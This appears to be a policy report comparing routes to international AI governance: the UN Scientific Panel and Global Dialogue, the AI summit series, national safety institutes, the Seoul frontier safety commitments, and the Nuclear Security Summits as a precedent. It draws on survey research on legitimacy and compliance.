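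Another complaint is that the *Preliminary Report* gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues noticed that this matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* makes the related criticism that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who create the technology. The Panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or its members' interests.

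The UN answers these concerns mostly with general safeguards. It requires Panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and it does not review or approve their findings. Members promise not to take instructions from any government. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* barred UN employees from applying for a seat. The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the Panel on matters of substance.

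These rules address one of the critics' worries better than the others. Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments could filter the Panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, and the rule against UN review suggests they cannot. But the UN has not committed to publishing the members' disclosures, so outsiders must trust whoever reads them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, while the IPCC keeps its experts' declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

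The Panel's members agreed broadly with the report without having to endorse every point, and readers cannot see who disagreed or about what. Agreeing on broad wording lets 40 people finish a report in four months, but it is less useful to a minister who wants to know whether the experts were nearly unanimous about a risk or almost evenly divided.

Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies, three of which they say the Panel could adopt on its own. It could publish its method for weighing evidence and reaching conclusions, release records of its deliberations, and report disagreements along with its level of confidence in each finding. The Panel has time to do this before its next annual report, which is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The other two remedies, stronger rules on conflicts of interest and pooled funding that no single donor controls, depend on the UN Secretariat and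 member states. Governments could take them up at the review of the Global Digital Compact, but that would reopen the argument over the Panel's independence that they failed to settle in 2025.

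## Does wider participation make rules more acceptable?

Supporters of the UN route claim that states follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. For this to be true, including more states has to make the body that writes the rules seem more legitimate, and that perceived legitimacy has to make governments more likely to comply.

### How the public judges international bodies

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested the first step on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Participants rated their confidence in an international organisation from 0 to 10. All but a control group first read one randomly assigned favourable sentence about the organisation, such as that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) responds on time to financial crises.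 Participants gave separate ratings for the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF.

| What people read about the organisation | Rise in average confidence |
|---|---|
| It has good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| It makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
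| It gives an equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the answers. An equal say had the smallest effect, about a quarter of a point, while the effect of efficient decisions was almost twice as large. The differences between the six are small, so their order is less certain than the finding that each sentence had a positive effect. Still, the results make it harder to defend a slow forum on the grounds that it is inclusive.

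An equal say had no significant effect for any of the three organisations separately. For the IMF, the other five sentences all had significant effects. For the UN's work on conflict, only the two about openness and democracy did, and for its work on climate change, none did. Smaller groups make real effects harder to detect, and people may already have had firm views on climate talks less than a year after governments signed the Paris Agreement.

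Another explanation is that people demand more of organisations with more power. The IMF has far-reaching authority, while the UN climate body has very little. If this is right, the Global Dialogue may easily seem legitimate because it cannot force anyone to act. A small group that controlled access to chips and models would have to meet a higher standard.

Dellmuth and colleagues think their experiment understates the real effects, because people usually hear about an organisation more than once and react more strongly to bad news than to good. Learning that a body excludes most countries might therefore reduce confidence more than learning that it gives them an equal say increases it, but the experiment used only favourable sentences, so it did not test this. They also cite Tana Johnson's earlier finding that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special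 say. The draft treaty on superintelligence would have this problem, because it gives the United States and China a veto each.

Unlike the evidence above, *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?* (Gampfer 2016) directly compares small clubs with a universal forum, on climate change. It used conjoint experiments with nationally representative samples in the United States and India. People judged possible agreements whose features varied at random, including the share of emissions covered, the benefits for members and the sanctions against non-members. Small clubs in themselves tended to receive little support, but support rose with certain designs, especially those that combined benefits for members with sanctions against non-members.

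The United States and India emit so much that most climate clubs would want them both, so the people who disliked small clubs were probably not objecting to their own country's exclusion. This makes the result more striking. The remedy is popular with people whose countries would impose the sanctions, but Gampfer did not survey people in countries likely to suffer them. Withholding chips from outsiders could similarly increase support for an American-led AI coalition at home while reducing it abroad.

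Public opinion is also only an indirect guide to what governments think. Most people know that the UN exists but not how it makes decisions, whereas diplomats know the procedures and are instructed to defend their country's interests. A government can ignore voters on a subject that few of them follow. Researchers know less about the attitudes of the people who create, run and contest international organisations than about public opinion, so Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021) surveyed 860 of them in several countries and sectors for *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*.

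### Whether legitimacy makes states comply

There is less evidence for the second step, from legitimacy to compliance. Scholars have linked the two within countries, for instance in people's willingness to help the police. But in January 2024, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk wrote in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* that nobody had systematically studied whether legitimacy makes states comply with international organisations.

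Researchers surveyed 978 officials at 35 organisations, including the IMF, the WTO and NATO. Each official read about an imaginary organisation and predicted whether its member states would follow its rules. The researchers randomly varied four features: who produced the organisation's research, how it monitored members, how it punished violations, and whether all members could take part in decisions or a few powerful ones dominated.

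By one estimate, open decision-making raised the odds of a more favourable prediction of compliance by about 30%, and economic sanctions raised them by about 40% compared with naming and shaming. If 60% of officials would otherwise have expected compliance, open decision-making would raise that share to about 66% and sanctions to about 68%. Using outside experts or independent inspections made no significant difference.

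The result for open decisions is less secure than the one for sanctions. In the main analysis, Tokhi and colleagues counted "don't know" as halfway between complying and not complying. When they left those answers out, the effect of open decisions was not statistically significant in two of five versions of the analysis, while the effect of sanctions was significant in all five. The survey's response rate was 8.4%, and it measured officials' forecasts of compliance rather than what states did.

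A more serious problem is that the researchers never measured legitimacy. They treated open decision-making as a sign of it and assumed that legitimacy was why officials expected better compliance. But states that help to write a rule can also make it less demanding, and so easier to comply with. If the officials had this in mind, inclusion would increase compliance by weakening the rules, which is what supporters of small groups fear. The description did not mention how strict the rules were, so the officials' answers fit either explanation.

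The officials also judged only how members would behave, but much of the case for the UN is about states that a small group leaves out. The dispute over the minimum corporate tax suggests that such states may sign up at first and challenge the rules later. AI governance doesn't yet provide a better test, because neither summits nor the UN has produced binding rules.

### What the Geneva meeting produced

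The first Global Dialogue showed that the UN could bring most governments to a meeting about AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, or 84% of the UN's membership, and over 60 ministers. By comparison, only 75 countries had joined at least one of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined in 2024, though attending a meeting is a smaller commitment than endorsing a text.

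Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. More than 500 called for the process to continue after July, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). These calls are modest evidence of support, since people who answer a consultation are probably more likely than others to want another.

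The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do a lot for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
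- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to work on this together.

Hardly any government would object to these four points, none of which mentions catastrophic risk, testing before release or a limit on any kind of system. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so it does not prove that 163 governments accepted them. At a press session recorded in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador said that the summary and the Scientific Panel's report would be the basis for the common understandings that governments are to reach in 2027. She described only one practical product, an online hub where governments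 and others can list AI projects already under way and look for partners.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions urged the co-chairs to adopt a precautionary approach and to call for bans or moratoria on the most dangerous uses, such as mass biometric surveillance and systems that meaningfully help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Neither request appears among the four areas of convergence. The coalitions also complained that they had few chances to talk directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in the discussions.

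Opinions of the Geneva meeting were mixed. In the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, more than one participant called it the first genuine opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. Aneja and Gupta welcomed the range of voices but pointed out that researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms under discussion. In their view, places to talk are no longer hard to find, but the UN has no authority to turn the talk into obligations.

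### Why governments put capacity-building first

In the written submissions, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That seems discouraging for anyone who wants the UN to work on safety, because only governments can vote there.

The ranking may exaggerate the disagreement. The consultation form (see the copy submitted by OECD, 2026) let each respondent choose up to four of the seven themes, so a government could choose both safety and capacity-building. If the organisers ranked the themes by how often each group chose them, capacity-building could come first even if nearly every government had also chosen safety. The result shows what governments most want from the UN, and their choice is unsurprising because most of them have no frontier developers and many have very little computing power.

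In a universal forum, those governments set the order of business. The United Nations put closing AI divides ahead of safe and trustworthy AI in its list of proposed themes. Aneja and Gupta criticised this order because it implies that more access to AI is always desirable and draws attention away from who profits when a risky technology spreads. A safety advocate could object that a two-day meeting has little time for the third theme on its list.

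But safety and capacity-building overlap where a country has nobody who can check the AI systems it buys. Speakers in Geneva said that developing countries need help evaluating models, setting standards for government purchases and reporting incidents. ITU quotes Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, India: "One of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity." A programme to train model evaluators would serve both priorities, and the record of environmental treaties suggests that offering help would attract members.

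Such a programme would need funding. The UN is planning a global fund for AI, but when a reporter asked in July how large it would be, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, could not give a figure. The programme could make AI safer in the countries that buy it, but it would not limit the few countries that build the most advanced models.

### Attendance and influence at the summits

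Participation in the summit series also widened, and much faster than at the UN. The table's summit figures come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), and most of the details about access come from *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026).

| Meeting | Participants | How civil society took part | Who settled the main text |
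|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 100 | Limited participation | Governments |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 | Steering committee and working groups, but restricted access to the main summit | Governments |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 600,000 | Working groups and official side events, but no access to the main sessions on the fourth day | Governments |
| Global Dialogue, Geneva, 2026 | Over 3,000 | Written submissions, speeches and side events | Two co-chairs |

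New Delhi had 6,000 times as many participants as Bletchley. It was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, and the figure includes members of the public, so it isn't comparable to a count of delegates at a negotiation. India also set up working groups beforehand and included civil society sessions in the official programme. One side event, held by the organisations of Hickok and colleagues, brought together more than 400 people.

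However, the organisers did not let civil society groups attend on the day the Indian prime minister spoke to heads of state and technology executives. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, also pointed out that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away altogether.

These groups would have had little influence over the declaration even if they had been in the hall, since the text was almost final before the summit opened. The working groups had met early enough to affect the outcome, but Hickok and colleagues found that wider participation did little to connect their discussions with the decisions governments made. They describe a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions.

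Hickok and colleagues lead organisations that want a larger role, and they do not trace what became of particular proposals. They also acknowledge that researchers and campaigners helped bring subjects such as equity and sovereignty into the summits' discussions. Shaping discussion has some value, but it is a weak form of influence when the next host can choose a different subject.

Governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration after the summit accepted a text they could no longer change. In Geneva, every delegation could ask to speak, but none negotiated the summary. UN members had much more say over resolution 79/325 because they negotiated it themselves. If taking part makes rules more acceptable because states can shape them, as Adan and others argue, then neither the 90 endorsements in New Delhi nor the 163 delegations in Geneva are good evidence that participation had this effect.

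### Earning legitimacy through results

Supporters of a small group can reply that outsiders will accept it once it works. The survey evidence partly supports this. Learning that an organisation solves problems raised people's confidence in it slightly more than learning that it gives an equal say. However, learning that it distributes benefits equally raised confidence about as much as learning that it solves problems. A group that made the world safer but kept the best models for its own members could therefore lose some of the confidence it gained by succeeding.

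Getting credit for preventing disasters is especially hard. When no catastrophe happens, outsiders cannot easily tell whether an agreement prevented it or the danger was never real. In the experiment, the researchers told people that an organisation was effective. A real group would have to convince the governments it had left out, and its members might keep the evidence secret for security reasons.

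Smaller successes are easier to show. Baerbock told reporters in Geneva that Grok, an AI system, had a feature that let users digitally undress women and girls in photographs. India refused to allow the feature, and it was removed very quickly, which anyone could check. Baerbock concluded that front-runners could act before all 193 UN members agreed. A group of states that tests frontier models could build a similar record by publishing the dangerous flaws that developers fixed before release and warning other countries about any left unfixed.

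A small group's success could help the UN. Falkner argued that climate clubs might restore some legitimacy to the wider UN climate regime, where shifts in power among states had slowed the talks. But a small AI group would need other countries' help with chips and data centres before it had results to show, so it could not count on its record to persuade them.

The UN, by contrast, already has wide participation but few results. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that democratic procedures might stop adding to confidence in an organisation that fails to solve problems, though they did not test combinations of features. Ministers who travelled to Geneva for the first meeting may send junior officials to later ones if the 2027 session also ends in a text that calls for no action.

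## Which route lasts longer?

Annual meetings can continue long after ministers stop attending, so how well a route lasts also depends on whether the meetings keep their purpose and whether governments and companies keep the promises they made there. The AI summits have continued, but safety is no longer their main subject, and some companies never did what they promised. The UN's bodies only began work in 2026, so their rules and funding are a better guide to their future than their short record.

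### How safety lost its place

The summits have continued since Bletchley despite changes of government in both Britain and the United States, and governments have volunteered to host them until 2028. Few diplomatic series without a charter, budget or permanent staff have done as well.

Only the first summit had "safety" in its title. South Korea and Britain called the second the AI Seoul Summit and gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. In Paris the emphasis moved to investment and adoption, and Oweke notes that several funding pledges and deals accompanied the change. India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or themes, including science and human capital. During that summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) observed that safety and security "once defined the agenda" but now competed with promises to speed up AI and spread it more widely.

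Each host chose subjects that suited it. Governments never decided together to drop safety, and the summits have no procedure for such a decision. India wanted business for its technology industry, which automation threatens, and a showcase for models trained on Indian data. When Switzerland first planned its own summit in 2025, its Federal Council hoped to strengthen the country's position in research and innovation and to draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. These are reasonable aims for a government paying for the event, and a host gets little credit for repeating what the last one did.

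Small changes of this kind add up. If each new host had an 80% chance of keeping its predecessor's main subject, there would be a 41% chance that the subject would remain after the four changes of host between Bletchley and Geneva. If a permanent steering group raised the chance at each change to 95%, the chance over all four would be 81%. Velasco and colleagues proposed a small permanent team partly for this reason.

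For now, continuity between summits depends on contact between one host and the next. Switzerland prepared its offer to host in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council, and the Swiss president has said he looks forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. Such contact helps with practical matters, but it does not oblige India to pass on what Britain wanted, or Switzerland to ask what happened to the risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul.

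### Whether safety returns in Geneva

A summit series without rules can also return to a subject it has dropped. Before the first Global Dialogue, Oweke saw early signs that the 2027 summit would again focus on safety and security. The Swiss plans published since then support a weaker prediction, because safety is only part of the agenda. The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and progress, and what the Swiss Federal Office of Communications calls "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

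Safe use is a narrower subject than that of the Bletchley summit. A hospital can use an AI system safely, with a doctor checking every result, even if the developer never tested whether the same model could help someone make a weapon. But the Swiss government has deliberately left the framework open to new developments. If another incident like the Hugging Face breach occurs before June, the hosts could give more attention to controlling advanced systems without changing either priority.

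Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of carrying out the government's objectives. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society will be able to discuss the subjects beforehand at a series of events called "Road to Geneva". The texts of the Paris and New Delhi summits were nearly final by the opening, so these events could matter more than the main sessions if they take place before officials settle the Geneva text.

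The Swiss Federal Council also hopes the Geneva summit will lead to partnerships and joint approaches with a lasting effect. Participants in an April 2026 consultation asked for open and auditable infrastructure and for tools that would stay useful after the summit, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026). Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, warned in November that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*). The government has not yet announced any specific commitment that it will ask other countries to make. The United Arab Emirates will be free to choose a different subject a year later, whatever the Geneva summit achieves.

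### The safety institutes

Some of the summits' results no longer depend on the next host. The British and American safety institutes, both announced at Bletchley, have their own staff and tasks, as do several that other governments founded later. All of them still exist in some form, but the two oldest and the network that connects them have dropped "safety" from their names.

| Body | Original name | Later names |
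|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| US institute | US AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (October 2026) |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

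In Britain, observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would not work on questions such as algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. It remained interested in severe risks, and it supports the *International AI Safety Report* and coordinates the international network.

The American institute changed more. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would turn it into the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. Its present duties, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its priorities are "demonstrable risks"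 such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. ("Super intelligence" here is the administration's term for AI in general.)

CAISI came out of the Bletchley summit on international safety cooperation, but some of its duties would have been out of place there. It assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries, including models from Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu. It also works for American dominance of international standards and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which could include rules that come from international safety cooperation.

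Its testing work has nevertheless survived an unsympathetic government and may be gaining importance. CAISSI has a role in the administration's plans for testing frontier models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, closer to where it makes decisions on AI. According to NIST, CAISSI has also published practices for dealing with incidents during training and testing, and is consulting until February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a user with a task.

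An institute is harder to abandon than a declaration because a government that closes one has to dismiss the staff, end the agreements with developers and find another way to do the tests. Some institutes also have multi-year funding. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million over four. Those sums are small compared with what developers spend, but they commit the two governments for longer than any host has been in charge of the summits.

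### The network of institutes

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their institutes. The network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy supported the plan in Seoul but take part only through the EU. Kenya is the only African member. China and India are not members, although India announced its own institute in January 2025.

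The network has kept the same members but narrowed its purpose. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it and agreed to focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change probably also made membership easier for the United States, which had just hosted the meeting. Two months later, NIST (2026) said the American institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement.

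The network's work is technical and fairly modest. In July 2025 its members ran a joint exercise testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. In San Diego they compared automated testing methods and reached a preliminary consensus. A year after the joint exercise, NAAIMES (2026), as the network now abbreviates its name, published a best-practice guide on third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI systems. According to UK AISI (2026), members also met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in the summer of 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference.

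Governments that share a method of measurement must still decide what to do with the results, but the thresholds ministers wanted at Seoul would have been of little use without a reliable way to tell when a model had crossed them. The network is working on measurement, where its members still agree.

### The companies' safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments give a clearer test of whether promises last, because they had a deadline. The number of signatory companies rose from 16 to 20, and each had promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published one.

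That is a compliance rate of 60%, which slightly overstates the commitments' effect because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Of the other 17 signatories, nine (53%) had published one. Some of these were late. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published the finished version in August 2025.

The eight companies faced no penalty from the summits, and the French hosts had other priorities. A few of the eight may also have had little to report, since a company that never builds a frontier model has less reason to explain how it would handle one. That excuse is weaker for companies competing to build their countries' most capable models.

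Publishing a framework is easier than keeping to it when competitors move faster. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Seoul commitments allow such revisions, but this one shows how one careless developer could lead others to lower their standards without formally withdrawing any promise.

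Governments have since made parts of the commitments compulsory. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe how similar requirements have spread:

- **California:** Since January 2026, every large frontier developer has had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
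- **New York:** A law signed in December 2025 provides for similar frameworks and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.
- **European Union:** A code of practice from July 2025 commits developers who sign it to define tiers of risk, including at least one for capabilities that no current model has. Signing is voluntary, but developers who do not sign must show in another way that they meet the binding rules of the AI Act.

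A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law in California, whereas in 2024 it risked embarrassment. But developers still write their own frameworks, so they keep much of the discretion they had under the Seoul commitments. Congress could also override the state laws, though Zhang and colleagues think a president generally could not do it alone.

In China, 17 companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Chinese regulations already require many public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment before release, but the assessment mainly covers harmful content and similar problems. Zhang and colleagues want the government to require frontier safety frameworks as well, and argue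 that these frameworks would fit into the country's existing emergency preparedness system.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the summit, since California lawmakers could have copied the frameworks that existed before Seoul. The summit did persuade some companies in other countries to write their own, which gave regulators more examples and made the idea look less like the policy of a few American firms. The promise is now more secure where a legislature has adopted it than where it still depends on the summits.

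### How the UN bodies could end

The UN's two bodies have more rules than the summits, but they could still disappear within a few years. The current mandate provides for only one more Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Scientific Panel's members serve until February 2029, and the General Assembly would have to appoint successors for the panel's work to continue.

Before then, governments will review the Global Digital Compact. They largely agree on the review's purpose but have not made its timing clear to outsiders. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives September 2027, while Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. If Oweke is right, as many as 15 months could pass between the New York meeting and a decision on whether to hold another.

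| What governments do at the review | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Renew both bodies | New members replace the first 40 | Meetings continue in their present form |
| Deepen the mandate | Reports could inform negotiations | Governments could negotiate a text or start talks on a legal instrument |
| Close both bodies | Work stops, perhaps before the members' terms end | New York is the last meeting |
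| Fail to agree | Members' terms run out in February 2029 | No third meeting has a mandate |

The last row shows an important difference from the summits. A summit takes place if one government wants to host it, whereas the UN's bodies need a new decision by the Assembly, which a majority can make. If most of the states that approved the Panel's members still support the UN's work, the United States cannot close the Panel or the Dialogue by voting against that decision.

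The Global Dialogue is likely to be renewed, judging by the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. Like the Global Dialogue, the forum is open to companies and civil society and cannot make binding decisions. It first met in 2006 with a five-year mandate, which governments extended for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, then made permanent in December 2025. Many people complained that the forum achieved little, but it cost governments little and threatened none of them, so few had a strong reason to end it. The Global Dialogue may last for the same reasons, though they would not make it more effective.

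Changing the purpose of a UN body is also harder than changing a summit's theme. The Assembly listed safe systems among the Dialogue's subjects, and a single host cannot remove that subject, though the co-chairs can still give any subject very little time. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the co-chairs reported after the Geneva meeting that governments differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". A purpose that covers seven broad areas is likely to last because nearly every government can find something in it to like.

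A funding shortfall is a more immediate danger to both bodies than a vote, because they rely on existing UN resources and donations. The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget and began 2026 with large unpaid bills. When the UN has to reduce spending, a new body with borrowed staff is easy to cut. Donors could keep the Panel going, but depending on them more would strengthen the complaints about its independence.

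American opposition could also weaken the two bodies without closing them. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, the climate panel. An AI panel could keep publishing reports without American support, as the climate panel can. But it would have more trouble getting information from the country where most frontier developers are based, and its findings would have less influence there.

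Governments made no promises at the first Dialogue, so the UN does not yet have a problem with broken ones. If the "common understandings" due in 2027 contain specific promises, UN staff could at least follow up on them each year, provided the Assembly extends the mandate.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

The closest precedent for the AI summits is the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. In 2009 Barack Obama called for an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and the following year he invited other leaders to Washington. The nuclear summits had no charter or permanent secretariat, the hosts chose the guests, and the declarations were not binding.

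| Summit | Countries | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2010 | 47 | A work plan and the first national pledges |
| Seoul, 2012 | 53 | Joint pledges by smaller groups of countries |
| The Hague, 2014 | 53 | 35 countries promise to apply international guidance on nuclear security |
| Washington, 2016 | 52 | Action plans for five permanent organisations and initiatives |

Membership of the Nuclear Security Summits grew a little at first and then stayed almost the same. Their subject stayed the same as the host changed from the United States to South Korea and then to the Netherlands, so a series of summits can keep its purpose without a secretariat. These summits had an influential sponsor, because Obama was president throughout and his officials stayed closely involved when other countries hosted. Their aim was also narrow enough that a new host could not easily replace it. The AI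 summits have had neither a constant sponsor nor a narrow aim.

The pledges were also unusually easy to check. A government might promise to send its highly enriched uranium abroad, convert a research reactor to safer fuel or ratify a treaty. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and had done so by March 2012. By the White House's count, countries made more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits and had carried out nearly three-quarters of them by 2016. The American government was judging its own project, however. Countries could also choose pledges they already meant to fulfil, so the figure is better evidence that they kept their promises than that the promises demanded much of them. Even so, several tonnes of dangerous material left sites around the world or went out of use.

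The Nuclear Security Summits used differentiated commitments, so countries that wanted to do more could join a group pledge, known as a "gift basket", without waiting for the rest. The 35 countries that promised in The Hague to apply international guidance did not include Russia, which has the world's largest stock of material for nuclear weapons. This approach produced many useful promises, but the countries with the most material could decline the demanding ones.

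Later in 2014 Russia announced that it would not help prepare the next summit. It objected that a limited group of states was trying to direct the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and other organisations. Relations with the United States had also collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea that March. The final summit went ahead without Russia, so it had no influence over the largest nuclear stockpile. The AI summits would face the same problem if the United States or China stopped attending.

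In 2016 the leaders prepared for the planned end of the summits by adopting action plans for the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Interpol and two international partnerships. About 40 countries also formed a contact group so that their officials would keep meeting. A few weeks later, an amendment strengthening the main treaty on the protection of nuclear material came into force. Governments had adopted it in 2005, but too few had ratified it until the summits put pressure on them.

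The permanent bodies have continued the work on nuclear security, but with less success than the leaders had hoped. The International Atomic Energy Agency still holds ministerial conferences on the subject, but the 2024 conference ended without an agreed declaration. Of the two partnerships, the one led jointly by the United States and Russia suspended its official meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The changes that needed no further cooperation have lasted best. Uranium that left a country in 2012 is still gone, and the treaty amendment still binds the states that ratified it.

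AI safety offers fewer changes of that kind. A test covers one model, and the developer must repeat it for the next model a few months later, when it may have stronger competitors and a new chief executive. The AI summits also have no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had inspectors and more than fifty years' experience when the nuclear summits began. The UN's Scientific Panel can study AI systems but has no right to inspect them. The network of institutes can test them, but it has only ten members, and each institute depends on its own government and, in many cases, on companies agreeing to give it access.
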